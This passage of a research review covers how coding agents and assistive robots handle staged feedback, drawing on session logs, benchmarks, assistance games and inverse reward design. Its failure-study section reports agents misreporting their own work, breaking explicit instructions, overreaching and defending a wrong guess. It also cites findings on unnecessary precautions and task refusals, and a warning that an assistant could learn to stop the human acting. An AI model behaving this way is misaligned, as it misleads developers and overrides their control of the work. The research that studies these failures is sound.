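Opening messages were about twice as long as later ones, averaging 1,003 characters compared with 499. Developers tend to give context first and react afterwards. Even among opening messages, only about one in six asked for something new, because most sessions began with existing work. Later messages were so much more numerous that 58% of all requests for something new came after the opening. An agent that treats the first message as the request and all later ones as corrections would misclassify most requests for something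 new.

A third of all messages had 50 characters or fewer. One developer wrote only "Nope, still gray." An agent that doesn't know what has already happened can learn almost nothing from such a message about what the developer wants.

To find out what tends to follow what, Tang and colleagues calculated a ratio called lift:

lift = P(next message has label B | this one has label A) / P(a message has label B)

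A lift of 1 means that A does not change the chance of B. Every label had a lift of at least 1.80 for being followed by itself, so developers tended to send the same kind of message repeatedly. One developer sent 27 modifications in a row. Redirections were 57% more common after a modification than in general, and reports that the last fix had failed were nearly three times as common after a description of a fault as in general.

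After one correction, another is therefore more likely. In the cup example, the robot that compared finished paths concluded the opposite from the owner's first push, becoming more confident that she wanted nothing else. However, the lifts do not prove that one correction leads to the next. Some sessions are mostly modifications and others mostly questions, so pooling them would produce a lift above 1 even if the order within each session were random.

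### Is more coming?

An agent can use session lengths as a base rate for whether another message will come. The median session had three messages, and 4,864 sessions (42%) had four or more. The longest had 156.

The median session length understates how long sessions are from the agent's position, because an agent receives most of its messages in long sessions. Each session has one last message, so 63,419 of the 74,998 messages (85%) were followed by another.

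The chance of another message also changes during a session. Tang and colleagues report the shares of several labels separately for sessions of up to three messages and for longer ones. Those shares match the overall ones only if the longer sessions contain about 86% of all messages, which leaves the shorter ones with about 1.6 messages each. Together with the median, this means that between 30% and 42% of sessions ended after a single message. The chance of a second message after the first is therefore roughly 60% to 70%, and the chance of a fourth after the third is between 70% and 84%. A developer who has already sent three messages is more likely to send another than one who has sent only the first, whereas someone working through a fixed list of five pieces gets closer to the end with each piece.

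Further messages from a developer do not always add to the same request. Modifications and redirections made up 29% of messages, so at most 29% of messages can have had one directly after them. In the other messages, developers asked questions, reported faults, started something else or told the assistant to carry on. In about a tenth of the longer sessions, developers typically gave a substantial instruction at the start and then mostly sent messages such as "continue", which add nothing to the request.

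The end of a session is also weak evidence that the developer has finished. Tang and colleagues found that the last message of one session and the first message of the next in the same project still tended to have the same label. Messages that depend on the earlier conversation, such as "works", almost disappeared at the start of the new session. The researchers conclude that developers often start a new chat to clear the accumulated conversation while continuing the same task. One developer asked the assistant to write a prompt for the next chat that covered all the remaining steps.

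The base rate also varies by tool. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including some with command-line agents, which usually work with less supervision. The median was again 3 messages for Cursor and Copilot, but 5 for Claude Code, 8 for OpenCode and 1 for Codex. People may give these agents different kinds of task, so the tool itself may not cause the difference.

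### Planned steps and discovered wishes

A developer may have planned her next message before she sent the first, or she may find out what she wants only when she sees the result.

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. Two of the 13 had plans of 70 and 71 steps, but neither had the agent carry out more than 6 steps at once. The median developer assigned 1.8 steps per prompt. Another developer, who was adding a way for users to score annotations from 1 to 4, listed three steps, said they would ignore one panel of the screen for now, and ended with "Please do just step 1 now."

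In that prompt, the developer marks his feedback as partial. He says he is leaving the panel out only for the moment, so the agent does not have to infer from his silence that it matters later. But a long plan may include steps the developer did not have in mind at the outset. Both developers with plans of 70 or more steps had built them with an agent's help, so they may have discovered some of the steps by reading a draft. Huang and colleagues also recruited mostly through their own networks, and people may plan more carefully when a researcher is watching.

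*DiscoverLLM* illustrates the other case with a user who wants a personal essay about a hard lesson. She dislikes the first draft's neutral tone but cannot say what would be better. She realises that she wants something restrained but revealing only after finding an emotional draft too much and a cooler one too distant. In simulations, *DiscoverLLM* compared models with and without an instruction to help users discover what they wanted. On a drawing task, the instruction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score for wishes discovered from 45.6% to 40.0%, because the model mostly asked questions that the simulated users could not answer. On creative writing, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 35.2% to 39.0%, because that model offered concrete options. The simulated users had unformed wishes by design, so these results don't measure how many real users do.

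Tang and colleagues read samples of the messages closely and found two reasons for revisions. Sometimes the output differed from what the developer wanted, as when one asked why the assistant was not following a file of preferences. In other cases the requirements had changed. One developer wanted to go back to a software library the project had used before, and another had added a field to one part of a program and needed the rest to match. The researchers did not count how often each happened.

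Neither source is quite a plan carried out in stages, although a developer following such a plan would also send one modification after another. Requirements can also change without anyone looking at the output and realizing they want something different, as when the developer who added the field had changed the program herself.

Developers may report faults in the order they find them. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which sets out a framework for how people supervise coding agents, notes that developers rarely check the work in one pass. They might first see how many tests pass and look at the rest later. A developer who complains about a failing test but doesn't mention the layout may not have opened the page yet.

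### How often people change their minds

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, tried to separate people who refine a goal from people who replace it. Their collection comes from developers who chose to record their sessions with command-line agents and publish them. The first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions. A language model read a timeline of each session and assigned the user to one of four types:

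- An expert nitpicker keeps the same goal and makes precise corrections to how the agent carries it out.
- A vague requester gives broad instructions and leaves the decisions to the agent.
- A mind changer revises what the agent should build.
- "Other" covers sessions that are too short or fit none of these descriptions.

In one example of mind changing, the user first wanted to hide a command and then decided to remove it altogether.

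Nitpickers were the most common type. Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding if the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept, and nitpickers accounted for 47% of even these sessions. Mind changers accounted for 5% of vibe-coding sessions and 10% of the others.

So most developers seem to keep their broad goal, which would favour an agent that treats a correction as an addition to the original request. *DiscoverLLM* goes further and assumes that users never abandon a wish once they have discovered it, which would be false in a minority of these sessions. The 5% and 10% probably understate how often people change their minds about something, because the model labels each session only by its dominant pattern. For example, a developer who makes twenty precise corrections and reverses one decision is still labelled a nitpicker.

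The labels are also unreliable. Two researchers agreed on the type in 71 of 90 sessions, and the model matched the label they settled on in 69 of 100. With nearly a third of the labels wrong, a group estimated at 5% or 10% of sessions could easily be half or twice that size.

Even perfect labels would not show whether a developer planned a request or discovered it after seeing the agent's work. Suppose an agent makes a blue button and the developer asks for a green one. She may have intended green all along and left it for later, she may have thought it too obvious to mention, or she may have had no opinion until she saw the blue. She counts as a nitpicker in all three cases because her goal is stable, and a log doesn't record when she decided she wanted green. Researchers could learn more by asking developers to write down, before each reply arrives, what they expect to ask for next. Requests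 that match the note would be planned, and many of the rest would be discoveries or reactions to faults.

The timing of interruptions hints at when people recognise a problem. In data up to September 2026, presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of agents' actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupted. Reading a plan seems to prompt objections before the agent has changed any code. That would suit both kinds of developer, because one can compare the agent's plan with her own and the other has something to react to. Part of the effect may come from the software, if it pauses at that point for the user's approval.

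### What a wrong guess costs

When an instruction leaves something open, agents usually guess. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back on about half of their prompts. The second figure includes users who changed direction in the middle of a task, so it is not an error rate. For example, "on second thought, skip the tests" counts as pushback even if the agent did exactly what the user had asked.

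The study of 20,574 sessions looked more closely at what had gone wrong. Its data are not independent of the other two collections, since it combines a newer and larger set of SpecStory chats with 5,785 sessions from *SWE-chat*. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In a second pass it discarded nearly half of the candidates because the quoted messages did not support them, which left 16,118 episodes. Two researchers checked 200 of these and accepted 93%. An episode could count under more than one heading:

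| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% |

The model attributed 44.10% of the misreadings to an underspecified instruction, which is about 1,900 episodes, or roughly nine per hundred sessions. The figure is approximate because the model's cause labels matched the researchers' in only 72% of a test sample. The largest group of complaints, however, concerned things the developer had said outright, so a better way of interpreting omissions would do little to prevent them.

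In one of the misreadings, a developer asked whether they could paginate a page of trending memes. The agent agreed but built infinite scroll, in which more items appear as the reader moves down, and called it pagination. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need because the page already had infinite scroll.

The word "paginate" didn't specify which controls to use, and the agent chose them without showing the developer the alternatives. Her question was then good evidence that she had expected pages to click through, but the agent took it to mean she didn't understand and defended its guess. She never said she wanted page buttons; Tang and colleagues infer it from her question, as the agent probably should have done.

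Overreach often begins when an agent infers a request that the developer didn't make. In one case, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides. The developer then explained that the whole presentation should be in landscape. About 39% of overreach episodes also counted as misreadings of intent.

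Most of these mistakes did little harm. In 90.50% of all episodes the developer lost only time, effort or trust, and in 8.44% the agent did damage that was easy to undo. In only 11 episodes was the damage hard to reverse, such as when the agent deleted uncommitted work. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their files, so a coding agent's wrong guess about pagination does much less harm than a robot arm's wrong guess about how close to carry coffee to a laptop. Early guessing is therefore more reasonable for a coding agent than for a robot arm, provided that the agent guesses only about things the developer can undo.

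Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) had a resolution visible in the log. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. Agents may notice their own mistakes more often than this suggests, because the data include only episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected. If an agent misread a request and fixed the problem before anyone complained, the data would not include it.

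The same rule hides misreadings that developers fixed without comment. According to *The Work Behind Delegation*, developers make a correction themselves when it is simple or when they expect more prompting to be inefficient. Such silent corrections could be common. In the first release of *SWE-chat*, developers deleted about 42% of the code that agents had written before saving a version of the project, and only 44% of it survived. By September the surviving share had risen to 59%. Some of the deleted code was probably temporary or belonged to an idea the developer had dropped. But when a developer silently deletes code that was based on a misreading, the chat can look the same as one in which the agent guessed right.

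## Coding agents tested on requirements that arrive in stages

Logs of real sessions show what developers asked for next, but not how a different agent would have handled it. In autumn 2026, three groups of researchers published benchmarks that address this gap. In each, an agent receives part of a programming job, changes the code and then receives more information from a simulated user.

### The same job given in three ways

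*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 jobs built from 34 public software projects. One concerns Excalidraw, a drawing program. The user first asks for a menu that creates new shapes from existing ones. Later requests cover connectors between the shapes, rerouting them when someone drags a shape, conversion between shapes, blur effects and clipping, and everything requested earlier must keep working.

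Each agent did each job under three conditions:

- **Everything at the start.** The user gives all the requirements in one message, and the agent has one working session.
- **Progressive requests.** The user gives the requirements in stages, and the agent responds once to each.
- **Progressive requests with reported faults.** If the code fails the tests at some stage, the user describes up to two visible problems. The agent has up to two more attempts before the next request.

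Each job was based on at least two real feature requests. AI agents did most of the construction, including dividing each job into two to eight stages and writing the user's messages. One agent wrote the tests, and another, which couldn't see them, wrote a working solution for each stage. The tests for a new feature had to fail on the previous stage's solution and pass on every later one. Human reviewers checked the jobs stage by stage, and 61 of 123 candidates remained. More than half of those have only two stages.

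The 12 models, which their developers released or updated between July and September 2026, include none from Anthropic or Google. These are the percentages of jobs in which all the requirements and the project's original functions worked at the end:

| Model | Everything at the start | Progressive requests | With reported faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5 | 62.3 | 70.5 |
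| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 54.1 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| Hy4-Preview | 47.5 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 65.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 63.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 36.1 | 49.2 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.1 | 49.2 | 60.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 39.3 | 47.5 | 57.4 |
| Hy3 | 21.3 | 32.8 | 36.1 |
| All models | 40.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 |

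Every model did better when the requirements came in stages, whereas the chat models in the snowball experiments did worse. But the conditions differed in more than timing. Agents processed an average of 6.9 million tokens per job when they got all the requirements at the start and 12.1 million when they got them in stages. The later messages also contained a hint, because the simulated user asked only for what did not work yet. And the user never withdrew an earlier request, so early work usually stayed useful, as it did when models translated a document two sentences at a time. An agent with the full list might do as well if it had the same number of sessions.

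The fault reports seem to explain the second rise. In that condition, 369 jobs succeeded without any report, close to the 378 successes with progressive requests alone, and another 100 succeeded after at least one report. However, agents got only 15.4% of failed stages fully working within their two extra attempts.

### Users who are vague or wrong

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks, 22 of which contain a second bug that the simulated user mentions only after the agent has fixed the first. Each task has a pool of facts that the user may reveal. If the agent asks questions, the user answers them. Otherwise, the user describes the most serious remaining fault.

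Wu and colleagues based the user's manner on real sessions with a commercial coding assistant, keeping the 13,530 of 20,859 that changed code. A language model labelled each user message by whether it described the symptom clearly or vaguely, and whether it suggested no cause, the right cause or a mistaken one. Some users gave up a mistaken idea when the agent argued against it, while others held on to it until they saw evidence. About 53% of sessions opened with a clear symptom and no cause, 23% with a vague symptom and no cause, and 19% with a clear symptom and the right cause. The researchers measured how often users moved from one manner to another, then drew a sequence of manners for each task in advance so that every agent met the same user. Users stayed clear and correct for five turns in only 0.72% of the real sessions, although many earlier benchmarks used a user who always is.

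The score for a session depends on how quickly the agent succeeds:

score = (K + 1 − k) / K if all the tests pass, and 0 otherwise

K is the number of turns allowed (5 for one bug and 8 for two), and k is the number used. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half. With one bug, an agent scores 1 if it fixes the bug on the first turn, 0.8 if it guesses wrong and then fixes it, and 0.9 if it asks a question and then fixes it. If the second turn is sure to succeed, asking therefore gives a higher expected score than guessing whenever a guess is less than 50% likely to be right.

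The researchers also gave the four leading agents 42 other tasks with a single instruction:

| Model | Single-instruction tasks | Solved in first turn | Solved by eighth turn | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.6% | 31.9% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.3% | 25.0% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.9% | 12.5% | 81.9% | 0.561 |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.5% | 18.1% | 80.6% | 0.569 |

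Fable led clearly on single instructions and in the first turn but was last of the four by the eighth, partly because it refused some tasks, which counted as failures. The final order is also fragile, since GPT-6 Astra's lead at eight turns was only one task in 72. Among all 11 agents, only 5 of the 55 possible pairs differed significantly in the number of tasks solved by that turn.

### Replaying a session with a different agent

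Recorded user messages may not fit what a new agent does. For example, a complaint about an early commit makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) therefore used language models to turn each of 89 recorded sessions into a list of the user's requirements, what would satisfy each one, and what had led the user to raise it. After each of the new agent's turns, a user simulator checks which requirements the agent has satisfied and which new ones now apply, then writes the next message in the user's style.

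In one recording, a developer asked for a small change to when a command prints its help text, and then for a review of the change. The review suggested adding a hint to explain why the text appeared, and the developer asked for the hint if it was small. The simulated user asked for the hint in a replay where the new agent's review suggested it, but not in one where the review didn't. Of the 491 wishes in the 89 sessions, 291 depended on something happening first, but most of those only required the agent to finish another request, and a user could have planned them from the start.

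To test whether the simulated user responds properly to an agent that acts differently, Kim and colleagues replayed each session with two agents. They told one to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. The score rewards an agent that needs less steering:

score = share of goals met × (real user's follow-up messages + 1) / (simulated user's follow-up messages + 1)

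An agent that meets 80% of the goals after three follow-ups, where the real user sent five, scores 0.8 × 6/4 = 1.2. The agent that avoided the actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. With three other simulators, that agent won between 51% and 56%, which is not significantly better than chance. One of those simulators could send only the recorded messages, and in 96% of its replays it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in.

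This tests the simulator, since the researchers had told the better agent what to avoid. They also compared five models on 58 of the sessions. In 35 of these, no request depended on a particular situation arising. GPT-6 Sol came first on those 35 and fourth on the other 23, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 came fourth on the 35 and first on the 23. Each model did each session only once, so these rankings could easily change if the sessions were repeated.

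### When the first version gets in the way

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a job in which code written for the first request can make the second harder to fulfill. The user wants a tool for searching program files, but at first asks only for searches of Python files for exact text and text patterns. The quickest solution might assume Python in the code that finds the files, reads them and reports the matches.

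The second request adds JavaScript and C++. The agent has to find every place where the program works only for Python, and rewrite it or add a special case. The third requires matches based on code structure, such as every call to a certain function whatever its inputs, which a plain text search cannot handle. The fifth adds Go, Rust and Java, so any special cases from the second stage multiply. In one solution, one function had grown to 117 lines by then, with branches for every kind of rule and every source of matches.

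An agent that kept everything specific to Python in one replaceable part would have satisfied the first request equally well. This would also have made other languages easier to add later, without supporting them yet.

Orlanski and colleagues gave 15 mostly older models 36 problems whose requirements arrived in stages, and each agent had to extend its own code. No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last, and in 77% of runs the program's complexity became more concentrated in a few complicated functions. Later stages may be harder, though. To measure the harm done by early code, the researchers would also have to let agents attempt a late stage from a clean solution.

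The 61 staged jobs give a rough test of whether early code often blocks later requests. If it did, agents that had the full list of requirements from the start should have had an advantage. Of 732 matched pairs of runs, the agent succeeded only with the full list in 47 and only with progressive requests in 130. Any harm from early code was therefore too small to outweigh the benefit of the extra sessions, at least in jobs this short. Individual runs could still go badly wrong. In one, Grok 4.6 broke a chat program while working on the second of six requests, kept adding features to the broken program, and ended with one of the six requirements working.

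An agent's narrow reading of feedback can also carry over into its next answer. In one of the bug-fixing sessions, the user complained that a date object could not be saved as JSON and suggested an option that returned text. The agent added an option called "as_string", which always used the same date format. When the user said the format had to be selectable, the agent extended "as_string", but the tests still failed. They passed only after the user mentioned that calls using "pattern" did not work. The project already used that name, so the agent could have looked for an existing name before inventing its own.

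### Building what nobody has asked for

Agents can also make the opposite mistake of adding features because more requests seem likely. Feng and colleagues estimated how often such guesses could be justified. AI annotators, with an author checking their work, judged what an agent could have known before each of the 147 later requirements. The general direction was foreseeable for 42, but only 16 were clear enough in form and low enough in risk to build early. Another 85 depended on information the user had not yet given.

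Agents had already built the 16 safer requirements in 44 of 179 cases (25%) before the user asked, and the 85 unpredictable ones in 1 of 956. Agents probably left some of the 16 unbuilt because those requirements were hard, not because they chose to wait. When they had not built one in advance, their first attempt after the request succeeded only half the time. The figures also leave out wrong guesses, since a feature the user never wants does not satisfy any later requirement.

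The benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting such features. One of Feng and colleagues' scores gives full credit if a later stage works before the user asks for it, and half credit if it works immediately after the request. An unwanted feature doesn't lower that score unless it breaks a test. In the replayed sessions, the simulated user ignores any kind of addition that the real user never reacted to.

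*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task to add one option to the part of an astronomy library that writes tables. An agent working alone wrote a 24-line change that passed the tests. When the researchers added a reviewer and a critic, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The agent then added a new reading function and removed an existing setting, and the tests failed. Either change could have caused the failure.

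Broader evidence is less specific. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) found that unnecessary precautions were widespread among eight models and unrelated to capability, but these precautions respond to imagined risks more than to imagined requests. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents' changes are consistently longer than the reference solutions on a standard set of tasks. Building narrowly can also make changes longer, if an agent copies code for each new case instead of generalising it.

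### Do simulated users continue as real ones do?

Only Kim and colleagues compared their simulated users closely with the real people. They stopped each recording before every user reply, had the simulator write that reply, and had a language model rate how similar it was to the real one. The average rating was 53.2 out of 100, and 44.9 when the simulator wrote three replies in a row. The other simulators scored lower. In replays with new agents, the simulated user asked for something earlier than the real user did in 33% of cases, asked for work the real user never requested in 52%, and left out a request that still applied in 21%.

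Sixteen developers also read replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three said the simulated user kept insisting on something when they would not have.

The other two benchmarks are weaker evidence of what people ask for next. Wu and colleagues took the user's manner from real sessions but wrote their own rules for the order in which the user reveals facts. Human reviewers checked that a user could plausibly say each message, which is an easier standard to meet than matching what a particular user said. In the 61 staged jobs, the requirements come in a fixed order regardless of what the agent builds.

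Simulated users are least realistic in how they end a session. Wu and colleagues removed their simulated user's option to stop, so it continues until the agent succeeds or the turns run out. Kim and colleagues let a simulated user give up on a wish after four turns without progress, but they treat everything the real user did not object to as accepted. They also take the end of the recording as the goal, though they acknowledge that the user may have stopped midway. Researchers who record new sessions could ask each developer at the end whether anything was still missing.

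## Robots that plan for feedback still to come

A robot that has worked out what to believe after partial feedback still has to decide what to do until the rest arrives. On the podcast TalkRL, the AI researcher Rohin Shah described an example from *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper he led. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't talk to it. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot doesn't know which. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie.

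### A plan with a question in it

Shah contrasts two ways of building such a robot. In reward learning, one part of the system infers what the person wants, and a second part acts on that conclusion. The conclusion can be a set of probabilities, but the second part cannot ask questions, so it cannot plan to make a crust now and ask later.

In an assistance game, learning and acting belong to the same plan. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a human and an assistant receive the same reward:

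R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the current situation, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant, and θ is the goal, which in this case is the filling. Alice knows θ when she acts. The robot knows only what it has seen so far. Their joint aim is to maximise

J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)]

The game with paperclips and staples was an early example of this setup. J is the total reward the human and robot can expect over all time steps t, with γ between 0 and 1 reducing the weight of later rewards. It includes no bonus for learning about θ, so a question is worth asking only if the answer would improve what the robot does next.

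For example, suppose the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie is worth 10, and a wrong one is worth 0. Alice will be back in three minutes, and the crust takes three minutes. Each minute that the pie is later than it could have been subtracts 1 from its value.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess a filling and start now | 10/3, or about 3.3 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then start | 10 − 3 = 7 |
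| Make the crust, then ask | 10 |

A robot that must finish learning before it acts can choose only between the first two plans. Shah also considered a robot that alternates between ten steps of learning and ten of acting, and concluded that this doesn't solve the problem. Such a robot would make the crust only as the first step of the pie it guessed Alice wanted, and if its turn to act lasted long enough, it would add the apples before she got home.

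With a single plan, the robot also has fewer questions to ask. A household robot that had to learn the whole reward function first would have reason to ask what colour Alice would paint her house and where she would hide if aliens came from Mars. In an assistance game, the robot can leave the question about aliens until they seem likely to come. It can also learn while helping. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl without waiting to see the whole recipe.

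### If Alice may not come back

So far, Alice was certain to return. Now suppose she returns after three minutes with probability p. Otherwise, she stays out until it is too late to ask her, and the robot guesses, though she will still eat the pie.

| Chance that she returns | Guess now | Wait, then ask or guess | Make the crust, then ask or guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
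| 20% | 3.3 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 0% | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Waiting idly is worse than guessing when p is below 45%. Making the crust first is never worse than guessing at once, because the robot would need the same crust for whichever pie it guessed. If cherry pie needed a different crust, starting on the usual one would already be a small bet against cherry.

Once the crust is ready and Alice still isn't home, the robot has to decide again. If h is the chance that she walks in during the next minute, waiting for that minute and then guessing is worth

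10h + 3.3(1 − h) − 1

If h is above 15%, this is better than the 3.3 from guessing immediately. A robot that ignores the penalty for delay will wait as long as there is any chance of an answer, so if a designer sets that penalty too low, the robot will never finish a pie.

Now suppose the robot can phone Alice, but interrupting her lowers the value of the outcome by 3. If there is an even chance that she returns, calling straight away is worth 7, slightly more than the 6.7 from making the crust and guessing if necessary. Making the crust first and calling only if she isn't back is worth 8.5, because half the time the robot doesn't have to call. As long as she will still answer the phone later, the robot does best to wait until just before it needs her answer, and call if she isn't back by then.

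### Lava that the designer forgot

The person who gives more feedback later may be the robot's designer. Designers usually write a reward function, see the robot misbehave, and revise it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt. Later the robot comes to a patch of lava, which she never thought about. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive through the lava.

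They treat the reward function she wrote, called the proxy, as evidence about the one she has in mind. Let w be the true weights and φ̃ the average feature totals of the paths the robot would take on the test map if it followed the proxy. Then

P(proxy | w, test map) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

This is the noisily rational human again, with reward functions as the choice set. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | proxy, test map) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

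Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. On a map without lava, every path has a lava total of zero, so the lava weight affects neither φ̃'s term nor Z(w). The robot's beliefs about lava therefore don't change if they were initially independent of its beliefs about grass and dirt. The cup's owner, by contrast, had the laptop in front of her when she lowered the cup, so she may have left the laptop alone on purpose.

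Z(w) is too hard to compute exactly, because each possible proxy requires its own planned path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, they sampled a limited number of proxies. In the second, they treated the proxy as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, and had the robot learn from those in the usual way.

Being uncertain isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose that the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and that going round the lava takes two extra steps at a cost of 1 each. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward saves the two steps and crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it prepare for the worst. It draws sample weights from the posterior and chooses

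best path = argmax over paths of [min over sampled w of w · φ(path)]

In the worst case, the penalty is 10 for crossing and 2 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also avoid a pot of gold if its designer had never mentioned gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be a better use of the posterior.

In tests of the method on simulated grids, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares on the new map were lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the proxy literally often did not. In another test, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The robot went to the place where both readings matched the target.

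In the harder tests, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and no feature for lava. It still avoided lava when the proxy was based directly on those numbers. It did much worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because that program could label lava as the target before the robot could consider that the label might be wrong. The simulated designer made the kind of errors the model assumed, and no real designers took part.

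### Asking for the revision early

A robot that avoids lava until its designer remembers to mention it may wait a long time. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the robot instead asks the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the comparisons that would reveal the most. This did substantially better in new environments than learning from a single proxy reward function.

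*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) starts from the way designers revise a reward function after the robot fails. The robot treats each version of the reward function as evidence about the situations the designer has considered so far, and it expects more versions. It looks for a situation likely to prompt a useful revision and shows it to the designer before deployment.

For a set of situations M₁ to M_n, their model of the designer is

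P(proxy | w, M₁, …, M_n) ∝ exp(β Σ R_w(path the proxy produces in M_i))

The robot scores a possible new situation M by how much it expects the designer's next revision to reduce its uncertainty:

f(M) = H[w | revisions so far] − E(H[w | revisions so far and a revision for M])

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a self-driving car has two equally likely candidates for the true reward function, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. On a crowded road, both would make it brake, so a revision for that road wouldn't show which is right, and f(M) is 0. On a quieter road, one would make it overtake and the other would make it hang back. If the designer's revision points to the right candidate 90% of the time, 0.47 bits remain and f(M) is 0.53, which makes the quieter road the better test even though it looks easier.

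He and Dragan found the same thing with a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. Their method chose situations that included a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward function led to a crash. With simulated designers, the method led to significantly lower regret than choosing situations at random or choosing those where other cars and obstacles were closest.

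They also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write reward functions over four rounds. There was no true reward function to compare the results with, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, stopping or leaving the road. The experts' reward functions led to the fewest violations when the new method chose the situations. In some of the situations that experts rated as the most revealing, the car broke none of the rules, though in several of these it narrowly missed another car.

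The same approach would help an owner who has not noticed the laptop, because the robot could show her the cup passing over it. But the method can only show what its simulator can produce, so if the simulator has no lava, the designer will not see any until the real robot encounters it.

A revision can also change what earlier ones mean. If the designer adds a new feature in the fifth round, the robot has to work out what each of the first four reward functions implies about that feature.

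This takes a lot of computing because, in each round, the robot has to plan a path for every candidate reward function in every situation it considers. With 500 candidates and 100 situations, that is 50,000 plans. He and Dragan reduced the computation by choosing one situation at a time instead of planning a series, and by assuming in the calculation that the next revision would equal the true reward function.

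### Houses with unknown blueprints

Assistance games have the same problem on a larger scale. In principle, the robot has to keep a probability for every goal the person might have and update all of them after each of her actions. Earlier researchers had worked with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft. It had to help someone build a house without seeing the plan, and there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each block that either player correctly placed or removed earned one point, and each mistake lost one point.

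Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, the assistant had so little information about the house that most of its changes were mistakes, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but they warn that this could encourage an assistant to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

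AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The assistant then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. Unlike the two-part design that Shah criticises, the search can take account of what the human may do later, and of what that would reveal. With a simulated human, the results were:

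| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Much of the computing happens during training. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training and let the network choose its actions directly, the assistant did just as well.

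In Minecraft, the foundation of a house is like the pie crust. The assistant can dig it out as soon as the human has outlined it, whatever the house will look like, but it needs much more information before it can add decorations. The assistant also learned to extend corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It treated the broken block as the start of a larger correction, which would have been wrong if she had only wanted a gap in the wall.

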